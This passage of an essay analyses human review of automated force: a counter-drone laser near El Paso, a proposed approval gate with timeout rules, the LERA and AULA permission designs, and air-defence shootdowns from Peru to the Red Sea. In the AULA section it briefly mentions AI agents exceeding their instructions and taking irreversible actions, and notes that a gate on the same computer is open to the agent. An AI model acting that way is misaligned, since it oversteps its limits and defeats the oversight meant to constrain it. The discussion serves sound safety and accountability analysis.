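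The FAA could not switch off the laser, so on the evening of 10 February it banned flights within 10 nautical miles, up to about 18,000 feet. By the time it lifted the ban the next morning, airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The FAA's objection therefore disrupted passengers and patients more than the people with the laser. It did lead officials to bring a joint safety test forward to early March, but it didn't prevent a second mistake two weeks later.

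Accounts differ on what the first shot hit. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the government had dealt with an incursion by a cartel drone. In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official said the object now appeared to be a foil party balloon, and CBS News' sources said the officers had brought down at least one party balloon. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser did not hit a target.

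Accounts also differ on how much the FAA knew. Kim and colleagues' source said that CBP used the laser without coordinating with the FAA. According to The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*, CBP had told the FAA it would use the laser during a ten-day window, but did not notify it when the laser was actually fired. Both accounts can be true, since notice of a window would have let the FAA object in general but not review a particular shot.

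The second mistake was shooting down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock. Reuters dates this to 25 February and 860 AM The Answer's *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026) to the 26th. The agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace. CBP had launched it without telling the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

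As far as anyone has reported, people decided to fire both times. The laser was reportedly a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment. The company's *LOCUST Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2026) advertises AI that helps to track, identify and engage targets. None of the reports on the two incidents describes what the software showed the operators, so it is unclear whether the software indicated that the balloon was a drone.

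The laser's automatic safety checks are better documented. When the operator presses "fire", any one check can block the shot, according to AV's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026). The wider command system can also block it if protected aircraft are nearby. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) describes a March test in New Mexico in which the Army's version of the laser shut down while tracking a practice target. The testers were puzzled until they found that an airliner approaching Albuquerque, many miles away, had come within about one degree of the laser's line of sight.

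This veto binds because the operator can't override it and fire. It relies on the identifying signal that airliners broadcast, so it wouldn't protect a party balloon, which broadcasts nothing. A similar block could probably protect the government's own drones if they were entered into the system, but CBP had not reported the launch of its drone.

In April the FAA and the Pentagon signed their agreement on the laser. A safety assessment had found that, with proper controls, the laser poses no undue risk to passenger aircraft (FAA, 2026). *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the agreement also allows pre-approved use under defined conditions. The FAA has therefore approved a type of shot in advance, much as a court might approve a rule for stopping boats. But the task force declined to give DefenseScoop the text, so an outsider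 can't check whether a particular shot met the conditions. When the military disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley that August, officials did not initially reveal whether the drones were in US or Mexican airspace (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). The FAA would need to know that to apply any condition about US airspace.

### A gate with one way through

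The laser's checks suggest a remedy for both cases. If every order to enforce has to pass through one gate, and only the reviewer can open it, a refusal takes effect without anyone having to read a message. Such a gate needs five states and a few rules:

1. When the detector raises an alert, the system opens a numbered case, marks it *flagged*, and sends it only to the reviewer.
2. The system then marks the case *held* and starts a clock. Nobody may enforce yet. If a provisional hold is possible, it keeps the target in place.
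3. If the reviewer approves in time, the case becomes *approved*. The approval names the target, the permitted action and the time at which the permission lapses.
4. If the reviewer refuses, the case becomes *refused*, and any hold ends.
5. If the clock runs out before a ruling, or an approval lapses before anyone uses it, the case becomes *expired*.
6. When a case is refused or an approval lapses, the system sends a cancellation to everyone who received the alert, including anyone to whom a recipient forwarded it, and repeats the message until each person acknowledges it.
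7. Before acting, the dispatcher, crew or weapon looks up the case. It may proceed only if the case is approved, the permission is still valid, and the target and action match.

At Kenwood, the reviewer would have refused the case by 7:06, and the principal would not have received the picture. If she had obtained it anyway and sent it on, the precinct would have looked up the case number and found the refusal. An officer who checked on the way could still have called off the response between 7:21 and 7:23.

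The lookup in rule 7 matters more than the cancellation in rule 6. Omnilert says everyone who received the Kenwood alert also received the cancellation. But a cancellation works only if every recipient reads it, while a lookup works as long as the last person before enforcement checks the case.

Review can't stop people from calling the police, and it shouldn't. A principal who looks out of a window and sees a boy with a gun must be able to call, whatever the camera system has concluded. Her call would be new evidence and open a new case, so the dispatcher has to ask whether the caller has seen a gun or only an alert. Without new evidence, a reviewer's refusal should be final. Otherwise an agency could resubmit the same case until it found a more agreeable reviewer, as some Utah police officers did by waiting for a different judge.

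Sending alerts only to the reviewer delays the response, and if the gun is real, two minutes matter a great deal to the people inside the building. The system could prompt the school to lock its doors immediately, without circulating a picture of a pupil or calling armed police.

### When the clock runs out

A case that expires without a ruling needs a timeout rule, which can be to release the target, keep holding it, or enforce. In the symbols used earlier, p is the share of flagged targets that are innocent, H the harm of a wrongful stop, and E the harm of missing a guilty target. Releasing everyone whose case expires does expected harm of (1 − p)·E for each case, while enforcing does p·H. Release is therefore the better rule when

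E/H < p/(1 − p)

In the example of the 10,000 boats, 91% of raw machine flags were false, which makes the right side about 10.5. Release then does less harm unless missing a smuggler is more than 10.5 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If only 27% of targets are innocent, as with boats Coast Guard officers have already looked into, the right side falls to about 0.37, and by the formula enforcement does less harm in many more cases.

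A deadline cuts off a larger share of refusals than of approvals, because Utah's judges typically took more than twice as long to refuse a warrant as to approve one. Suppose both kinds of review follow the exponential distribution used earlier, with the Utah medians, and judges have six minutes and no queue. About 23% of the approvals and 55% of the refusals would come too late. Refusals made up 7% of first rulings in Utah but would make up about 15% of the late ones, so a system that enforces whenever time runs out would act on requests that the reviewer was more likely than usual to refuse.

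The expected harm of holding is p·h, where h is the harm of being held. If the eventual ruling is correct, continuing to hold is better than releasing as long as h is less than E·(1 − p)/p. For the raw flags, that limit is about a tenth of E. Because h grows as the hold continues, a hold needs a second deadline, after which the target goes free.

The timeout rule also determines who gains from a slow reviewer.

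| Timeout rule | Kind of harm it suits | Example | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A wrongful stop does serious or lasting harm, and the agency can accept some misses | Armed officers stopping a driver because of a machine's flag alone | The target |
| Keep holding, up to a second deadline | Being held does little harm at first, and the target would otherwise disappear | A container of machine parts, or a disputed sum in a bank account | The agency |
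| Enforce | Great harm is moments away, and a mistake would cost only property | An uncrewed drone diving at a fuel depot | The agency |

Under the last two rules, an agency that also pays for the reviewers has a reason to hire too few of them. Under release, the agency bears the consequences of delay, which it can reduce by paying for more reviewers or sending them fewer false alarms. This is a good reason to make release the default and require an agency to justify anything else.

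Enforcing on a timeout also gives the gate a second way through. If a legislature allows it, the log should still record the case as expired and never as approved, so that a court can later see that nobody ruled. (A broken radio link has the same effect as a slow reviewer, and in air defence it may be the more common problem.)

None of the three rules suits a school. If the reviewers had not answered the Kenwood alert, releasing might have meant ignoring a gunman, and enforcing would have meant sending armed police to a boy with a packet of crisps. In such cases the system can default to a milder action than the one under review, such as locking the doors and sending one officer who has seen the picture to take a look.

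### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act addresses false matches in remote biometric identification, including face recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A court's permission for live face recognition doesn't cover each match, so this rule is the Act's main check on individual matches.

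Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person check if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These uses are the most likely to end in a stop. The check does not apply until 2 December 2027, when the 48-hour rule for searches of recordings also starts.

How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Take the earlier example of cameras outside a stadium that wrongly match five people in an evening. If one checker catches 80% of false matches, one innocent person an evening gets through to a possible stop. If a second checker is equally good and makes entirely separate mistakes, only 4% of false matches get past both, which is one person every five evenings. But suppose half of the matches that fool one checker would fool anybody, because the two faces really do look alike. About 11% then get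 past both, or rather more than one person every two evenings. (All these figures are illustrative.)

The Kenwood image may have been of this kind. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner it still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

A second checker also loses some correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them, the two together reject nearly 10%.

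The two people need not be independent of the police or of each other. The Act's preamble allows both to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. It also suggests that a log entry is enough to record their checks, so neither has to give reasons.

A requirement for two confirmations also leaves open what happens when a third person disagrees. At Kenwood, a member of Omnilert's monitoring team had verified the image, and the principal took the alert seriously enough to pass it on. Three people with more authority had cancelled it. Article 14(5) does not cover gun detectors, and the principal might not have had the authority it requires. But a system that only counts confirmations could have reached two and gone ahead. In the gate described above, a refusal by an authorised reviewer blocks enforcement however many others confirm the machine's result.

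### Building permission into the machine

The gate still depends on a dispatcher or crew looking up the case. Two proposals from 2026 would make the machine itself unable to act without permission.

In January, Liu (2026), in *LERA*, argued that automated systems can usually act by default, and that human approval is an extra step people can skip when they are in a hurry. LERA reverses the default, so that a system can do nothing until somebody has judged that it may act. It has two parts:

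- LERA-J forms the judgment. It can draw on people, fixed rules and algorithms, but it can't carry out any action. Its only output is a signal that execution may go ahead.
- LERA-G is a gate on every path to action. It opens only for a valid signal from LERA-J, which no other part of the system can produce.

Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, which passes no current until someone closes it. The signal could be a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and any machine can check. For the border laser, an FAA signature would be one more required vote, and without it the laser would not fire even if the operator pressed "fire".

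Liu does not report building or testing LERA. The laser's shutdown in New Mexico is some evidence that a hard block of this kind is practical, but the laser's system checked whether an aircraft was in the way, which is much easier than checking whether a shot is lawful.

LERA is also less useful once a machine has already acted. Blocking by default has a clear meaning for a laser that hasn't fired. But if software has locked a container, opening the lock is also an action, and a gate that blocks all actions would keep the owner's goods locked up indefinitely. The designer has to choose which action the gate blocks, which is again the choice between releasing and holding. Liu accepts that waiting for a judgment will slow systems down and considers the delay justified where the consequences are irreversible. That is persuasive for confiscating a ship, but less so when failing to act is also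 irreversible.

The second proposal, from November, is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem: existing technical standards can show that a software agent had access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The paper's definition of an agent includes drones, robots and autonomous weapons.

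In outline, under AULA an independent registry would record each AI system and link it to at least one identified person or organisation. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can also evaluate, would set out what the system may do, and cryptography would tie the two together. Before each action, software would check it against the instrument, which could also incorporate the legislation and court rulings in force at that moment. Revoking the system's authority would work as a legal kill switch.

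For instance, a coast guard's drone boat might carry an instrument that lets it follow any vessel, but fire at the engines only with a court order and a crewed ship within five miles. Software can easily check the distance and the order's signature, but it would have much more trouble with a condition such as "reasonable suspicion". AULA provides for both fixed clauses and semantic evaluation, in which software interprets what the words mean. If software decides whether a suspicion is reasonable, a machine is again judging the individual case, and a court has at most approved the rule.

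The registry is probably the most useful part for someone who has been stopped. When an officer told Grace Knowles that her travel patterns had triggered a flag, she had no way to find out whose software had produced it. She could have looked that up in a registry of such systems and included the name in a complaint.

AULA is also untested. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, along with a formal threat model, which would set out how someone might attack the system. Lacking both is a serious gap in a design meant to restrain software that may work around its limits. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. A gate that runs on the same computer as the agent is vulnerable to it. The paper describes a commercial NVIDIA platform that can quarantine an agent from separate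 hardware, and a gate for a laser or a drone boat would need at least that much separation.

Both designs also depend on accurate sensor data. If a tracking system has confused one boat with another, a court order for the first will open the gate for a shot at the second. Checking the signatures won't reveal the mistake, because they will all be valid.

Neither proposal specifies who appoints the reviewer. Liu leaves the choice of judge to whoever governs the system, and addresses whether a judgment takes effect, not whether it is right. An agency could comply with LERA by giving the key to a junior officer who approves every flag above 0.75. Blycha and colleagues want an independent registry, but they leave its governance open, and recording who owns a drone does not involve reviewing the drone's decisions.

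The most practical way to keep the agency from approving its own decisions is to give the secret key to a court or another outside body, which would need staff on duty at night and at weekends. The agency will probably ask for a spare key for emergencies. If it gets one, each use should automatically open a case before the outside reviewer, because otherwise the agency can avoid review by declaring an emergency whenever it is busy.

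## Aircraft and missiles: review in minutes or seconds

An agency that may act without outside review in emergencies will face many emergencies in the air, where a suspect aircraft can cross a border or reach its target within minutes. Air forces mostly guard against mistakes by requiring a list of checks and a senior officer's permission. Official inquiries into several shootdowns have reconstructed what happened to those checks, often to the second. The officers whose permission was required belonged to the chain of command that fired, so none of them was an external reviewer. But an external reviewer would have had the same few minutes and the same crowded radio channels.

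### Peru's drug flights

Between March 1995 and April 2001, CIA tracker planes helped the Peruvian Air Force find light aircraft suspected of flying coca paste to Colombia, and Peruvian fighters shot down 15 of them. The CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) describes what had to happen first:

1. Identify the plane from its registration number or flight plan.
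2. Call it by radio, on at least two frequencies.
3. If radio contact fails, fly in front of it and signal it to land, for example by rocking the wings or lowering the landing gear.
4. Fire warning shots, with permission from the regional commanding general or, in his absence, his chief of staff.
5. Ask the general again, and only then fire to disable the plane. The general must check that the crew has completed the earlier steps.

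The tracker had radar, an infrared camera and a video recorder, but people made every decision. A Peruvian officer on board relayed messages between the fighter and the commanders on the ground, and the American crew had no formal say.

At about 9:40 a.m. on 20 April 2001, a tracking aircraft detected a floatplane carrying an American missionary family, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), the result of a joint inquiry with Peru. The tracking aircraft's pilot decided not to fly close enough to read the registration, in case the floatplane fled across the border. Peruvian officers found no active flight plan for the floatplane, which made it suspect. Staff at an air base in Iquitos knew that the missionaries' plane had spent the night near the border, and they wanted to be sure nobody mistook it for a smuggler's. At about 10:00 they asked the control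 tower about it by its registration, OB-1408, but they did not tell the command post.

The tracker's video recorded the rest:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:35:12 | The fighter sights the plane |
| 10:36–10:37 | The Peruvian officer calls it on three frequencies |
| 10:38:08 | The fighter reads the registration |
| 10:39:31 | The officer orders warning shots, without permission from the ground |
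| 10:39:53 | The fighter asks to shoot the plane down |
| 10:40:35 | The officer passes on the request |
| 10:41:32 | The command post approves it |
| 10:44:18 | The officer reports the registration and asks again; approval follows within seconds |
| 10:48:00 | The fighter makes the pass that hits the plane |

Bullets killed Veronica Bowers and her baby daughter and wounded the pilot, who landed the burning plane on the river.

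The missionaries' pilot did not hear the radio calls because he was listening on a different radio. One of the three frequencies had reportedly been out of use for about four years. The joint inquiry found that the fighter fired at least two bursts of warning shots, which went unseen, but the inspector general found no sign of any warning shots.

The 57 seconds between request and approval included a telephone call to the general in Lima, so he could hardly have checked four earlier steps. The fighter's crew had known the registration for more than two minutes, but nobody had sent it to the ground. When the officer did report it, witnesses at the command post said they never heard it.

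The American pilot said the plane was not flying like a smuggler's, and suggested following it to Iquitos and checking it there before anyone fired. The Peruvian officer did not understand his English. The U.S. Department of State blamed language problems, overloaded communications, shortened procedures and people who looked only at their own part of the job.

### Haste or habit

Seven years later, the inspector general found violations in all 15 shootdowns. The table covers the 14 before the missionaries' plane.

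| Failure | Earlier shootdowns affected |
|---|---|
| No visual signals | 14 |
| Breakdown in the Peruvian chain of command | 13 |
| Too little time for the steps and a response | 9 |
| No proper identification | 8 |
| No warning shots | At least 8 |

Time pressure explains some of this. People in the programme said the steps took five to ten minutes, and the target then needed time to respond. A plane near the Brazilian border could be gone by then. In six of the earlier cases, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and the shootdown phase.

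But crews skipped the visual signals every time, however long the interception lasted. The written procedures of 1997 and 1999 also omitted them. One American pilot said the Peruvians had considered the signals too dangerous. Eleven of the 15 shootdowns took place in daylight, although many participants argued after the missionaries' deaths that most had happened at night, when signals were impractical.

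The missionaries' plane was not about to escape either. It was flying at 115 knots, slower than the fighter could safely fly, and its pilot expected to reach Iquitos in 40 minutes. Its course along the river could also have led towards Colombia, and there was rain ahead, but the tracker had followed it by radar for nearly an hour. The crews could have kept following it while somebody looked up the registration. By 2001 they seem to have acted more from habit than from urgency, though the earlier chases near the border probably helped form that habit.

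The habit went uncorrected because the reports were false. CIA officers had to report any departure from the procedures, and one told investigators that reporting departures would have shut the programme down. After a shootdown in July 2000, the base reported completing everything from radio calls to warning shots in two minutes. Headquarters sent congratulations to "all hands", but the inspector general later considered the reported timing physically impossible.

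The people running the programme also had no way of learning how often it was wrong. According to CBS News, a US congressman said in 2008 that the joint inquiry knew of no earlier case of mistaken identity, but that most of the planes had crashed in the jungle and nobody had established whether they carried drugs.

In ABC News' *Statement from the CIA on the 2001 Peru Shootdown* (2010), the agency replied that its staff had no authority to direct or prohibit Peru's actions and had protested the identification of the plane. That is a fair defence of the crew's conduct that day, but it doesn't excuse six years of inaccurate reports. It also means that the people with the best reasons for doubt could not stop the attack.

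### What US law now requires

In 1994 the US Justice Department warned that Americans who helped to shoot down civil aircraft could be committing a crime. Congress responded by granting conditional immunity. The current version of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, protects foreign and American personnel only if there is reasonable suspicion that the aircraft is mainly engaged in drug trafficking. The president must also have certified to Congress within the previous 12 months that drug trafficking poses an extraordinary threat to the foreign country's security and that the country has procedures to protect innocent life. Those procedures must include effective means to identify and warn an aircraft before anyone uses force against it.

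Congress added the 12-month limit in December 2001, after Peru had operated for more than six years on one presidential determination. The same amendment requires the president to report to Congress each year on the procedures, the training and other measures used to make crews follow them, the American help, and the interceptions.

Colombia was the only country with a certificate in 2020. That year it responded to 108 suspect flights over its territory and the Caribbean and visually identified 95 of them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Annual Report of Interdiction of Aircraft Engaged in Illicit Drug Trafficking* (2021). It also helped ground 41 aircraft during inspections at airfields, where a mistake is much easier to undo. The U.S. president certified Colombia again in August 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of U.S. Drug Interdiction Assistance to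 the Government of Colombia* (2025).

Like the yearly approvals under section 702, a certificate covers procedures rather than particular shots, and it depends on accurate reports. Peru's procedures looked rigorous when President Clinton approved them, and CIA officers then repeatedly told Congress that crews were following them. A stronger law would require someone outside the programme to review the video of every shootdown. An outside reviewer could have noticed the missing signals after the first shootdown, in May 1995.

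### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew had about seven minutes from take-off to identify the aircraft, warn it and tell the regional commander what they intended to do. The captain had less than four minutes from when he learned of a possible threat.

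Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the plane automatically, while people identified it and decided to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation (1988) found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But a sailor reported a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and others reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

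The crew broadcast repeated warnings, most of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The captain told his commander that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching and that he intended to fire if it kept coming. The commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the plane first. So the commander reviewed the decision, but he relied on the ship's mistaken identification of the plane. The captain of a nearby US frigate, who had his own ship's radar data, judged the plane harmless.

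Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. He did not blame the computer. More time might have helped the crew notice that the altitude was rising, but an outside reviewer who was told only "F-14, descending" would probably have approved the shot too.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, whose two crew members died. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had to check whether the target transmitted a friendly identification code and met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. They got no friendly reply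 and fired in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) listed several causes. The software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was working alone, without the communications it needed for a wider picture of the air traffic. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

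A few more seconds might therefore have saved the Tornado, even without a reviewer. But it's harder to say the crew should have waited, since a real missile would have hit them.

On 2 April a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they became ready. If so, the officer did not mean to authorise a shot, and there was no separate decision to fire that anyone could have reviewed.

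In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance. It found that the identification equipment worked poorly, that the batteries had too little information about what else was in the air, and that the system relied heavily on automatic operation. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

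### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit had recently moved, and Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that its crew had not realigned the system with north. The system's alignment was off by 107 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be in the south-west instead of the south-east.

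The operator had to report the target to a coordination centre and wait for an order. He sent his report about 25 seconds after detecting the plane, but it never reached the centre. He fired a missile about 20 seconds later and a second one half a minute after that.

The radar supplied the false direction, but a person classified the target and launched the missiles. Under the unit's rules, an operator who asked for permission and got no answer was not allowed to fire. Iran had the safer timeout rule, but the launcher could fire without an order, so the rule worked only if a frightened operator obeyed it.

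Iran investigated its own forces, and a Canadian government team found Iran's explanation incomplete. The team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It blamed Iranian authorities for failing to close the airspace when they expected an American response. Closing it would have protected the airliner whatever happened to the message.

### The Red Sea and the Gulf

Better equipment has not ended these mistakes. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another as they returned to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The ship fired two missiles within about a minute, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), which reports on the Navy's investigation. The investigators called the incident entirely avoidable.

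The crew had to work out whether each aircraft was friendly, using its identification signal, shared radar data and the plan for the jets' return. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes how these checks failed. The ship's identification system malfunctioned, as did the radar on an early-warning aircraft. A helicopter landing reduced the ship's own radar coverage. The watch was changing, and its members did not understand the return plan. The jets appeared as "unknown". Hours earlier, Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and anti-ship missiles in response to an American attack, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

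The Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, also blamed a lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that too few people on the ship challenged the decision. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that one warning did arrive, a voice call of "Stop shooting at us", and that word of possible friendly fire then spread while the ship could still launch more missiles. A missile passed close enough to shake the second jet, and the crew then watched the missile fall into the sea.

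Three American F-15Es were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait in the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Congressional Research Service data cited in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). A Kuwaiti fighter misidentified the jets and hit each with a missile shortly after an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. All the crew members survived.

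On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, US Central Command said its preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026; CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The full investigation continues, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that an American official told CNN such near misses "have been common" there because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them. None of these accounts attributes the decision to fire to software.

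### Which cause could a reviewer have removed?

Too little time, lost communications and a wrong first classification often occur together, but they need different remedies. The table leaves out the incidents involving the F-15Es and the F-16, whose causes are less well documented.

| Case | Time before the shot | Communications | First classification | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
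| Peru, 2001 | 68 minutes from detection | Working, but crowded and in two languages | Suspected smuggler | The registration number and a few minutes to check it |
| Iran Air 655 | About 7 minutes from take-off | Working | F-14 fighter | Radar data from the ship or another source |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute to decide | No link to a wider air picture | Anti-radiation missile | A working link and an answer within seconds |
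| Flight 752 | About 45 seconds from detection | Request lost | Threat in the wrong direction | A working link and a separate record of civilian flights |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Two missiles within about a minute | Data link dropped in and out | Unknown aircraft | The jets' return plan and their correct positions |

Only in the Tornado case did lack of time alone come close to ruling out review. Faster messages would have helped in the Tornado and Flight 752 cases, but not in that of Iran Air 655, where the request reached the reviewer. That reviewer needed evidence not already interpreted by the ship's crew.

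The same problem would have remained in Tehran even if the operator's report had arrived, because an officer who saw only that report would have relied on its 107-degree error. With the airport's departures on a separate screen, the officer might have noticed that the supposed attacker appeared just as an airliner took off, and that the operator's report did not mention the airliner.

### Reviewing the settings instead of the shot

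When an engagement happens too fast for an outsider to rule on it, one can still rule on the conditions under which a crew may fire, because there is time for a full hearing on those conditions.

The simplest protection is to keep civilian aircraft away from nervous missile crews. An aviation authority can close the airspace or approve corridors in which crews may not fire without further checks. Corridors are weaker than closure, which requires no judgment about any particular aircraft. Iran Air 655 was inside a corridor when it was shot down, and a launcher whose north reference is wrong would put the corridor in the wrong place. An enemy can also fly down a corridor, so a commander is unlikely to ban all firing into it.

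Weapon-control status determines what a crew may shoot at. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The choice between "free" and "tight" matters most for an "unknown" aircraft, which a crew may shoot at under "free" but not under "tight". A reviewer could require a reason for choosing "free" and set a time for it to expire.

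However, self-defence is an exception to all three. The battery shot down the Tornado under that exception because the software had labelled the aircraft a missile aimed at the battery. The reviewer therefore has to examine the software's criteria as well. Before the war, a reviewer could have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had, how closely a descending Tornado resembled them, and what the battery's crew should do if the link to headquarters failed.

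Automatic mode needs its own limits on which kinds of target it covers, in which directions, at what heights and speeds, and for how long. The F/A-18 case also suggests that making the launchers ready should never be enough to fire a missile if the crew thinks it is only preparing. A missile battery could also have an automatic block for known flights, like the border laser's, but this would not protect an aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, as the Tornado's probably had.

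Records come too late to save the people on an aircraft that has been shot down, but they can protect people on later flights. Aegis had stored the data that let Fogarty show Iran Air 655 was climbing. Peru's tapes were nearly as good, yet 15 shootdowns took place before an independent investigator compared the tapes with the reports. People running a programme that seems to be working have little reason to look for their own mistakes, so an outside body should automatically receive the recordings after every engagement, including the successful ones, and be able to suspend automatic mode.

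### When should a machine fire by itself?

The case for automatic fire is strongest against missiles. In an illustrative case, a missile skims 5 metres above the sea at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect it about 28 kilometres away, 40 seconds before impact. If the system needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track, and the interceptor must leave 13 seconds before impact to hit the missile at a safe distance, the crew has 17 seconds to decide whether to fire. If four missiles arrive together, that is about four seconds each. Requiring a person to approve each shot might save an innocent aircraft, but it could also lose the ship and everyone aboard.

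Supporters can add that a ballistic missile doesn't fly like an airliner, so a machine should seldom confuse them. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged those engagements successful. Adding the two allied aircraft to those nine missiles makes p, the share of innocent targets, 2 in 11, or 18%. By the earlier formula for a timeout, firing would then do less harm than holding fire if shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

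The main objection to automatic fire, which that average obscures, is that the setting stays on between attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, thousands for every enemy missile. During a missile attack, most tracks that look like missiles probably are missiles, but when aircraft are returning and no attack is under way, nearly all of them will be mistakes. In those hours p is close to 1, and automatic fire does almost nothing but harm. The board similarly said that Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews were not facing.

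Automatic fire could therefore be off by default and switch on only when a separate sensor, such as an early-warning satellite, detects a launch. It would switch off after a fixed time unless the crew renewed it and gave a reason. With a ten-minute window for each of the nine missiles, for example, automatic fire would have been on for 90 minutes in a 30-day war, about 0.2% of the time. Months in advance, an outside reviewer could approve the length of the window and the kinds of target.

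This works less well against sea-skimming missiles and small drones, which satellites may not detect in advance. A crew that expects them at any moment has a reason to leave automatic fire on for hours. The commander could keep friendly aircraft out of the sector the weapon covers and switch to manual fire before letting any back in. For that to work on the *Gettysburg*, the watch would have needed to know when the jets were due.

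## Armed conflict: who may review a decision to use force

The commander who allowed the USS *Vincennes* to fire on Iran Air 655 served in the same navy as the ship's captain. The law of war did not require a more independent reviewer, because it makes the attacker responsible for avoiding mistakes.

The main rules are in Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol, which also requires legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers treat the core of Article 57 as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

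### What an attacker has to check

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimise it;
- hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Attackers must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

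Several states declared when they joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew with 17 seconds to decide is therefore required to check less than a planning staff with a week. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. This works like a rule that releases a person or property when the time for review runs out, except that the attacker also judges whether there is any doubt.

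No one outside the armed forces has to approve an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but these advisers work for the armed forces. The protocol also sets up an international fact-finding commission, which can investigate only after an attack and only with the consent of the states involved.

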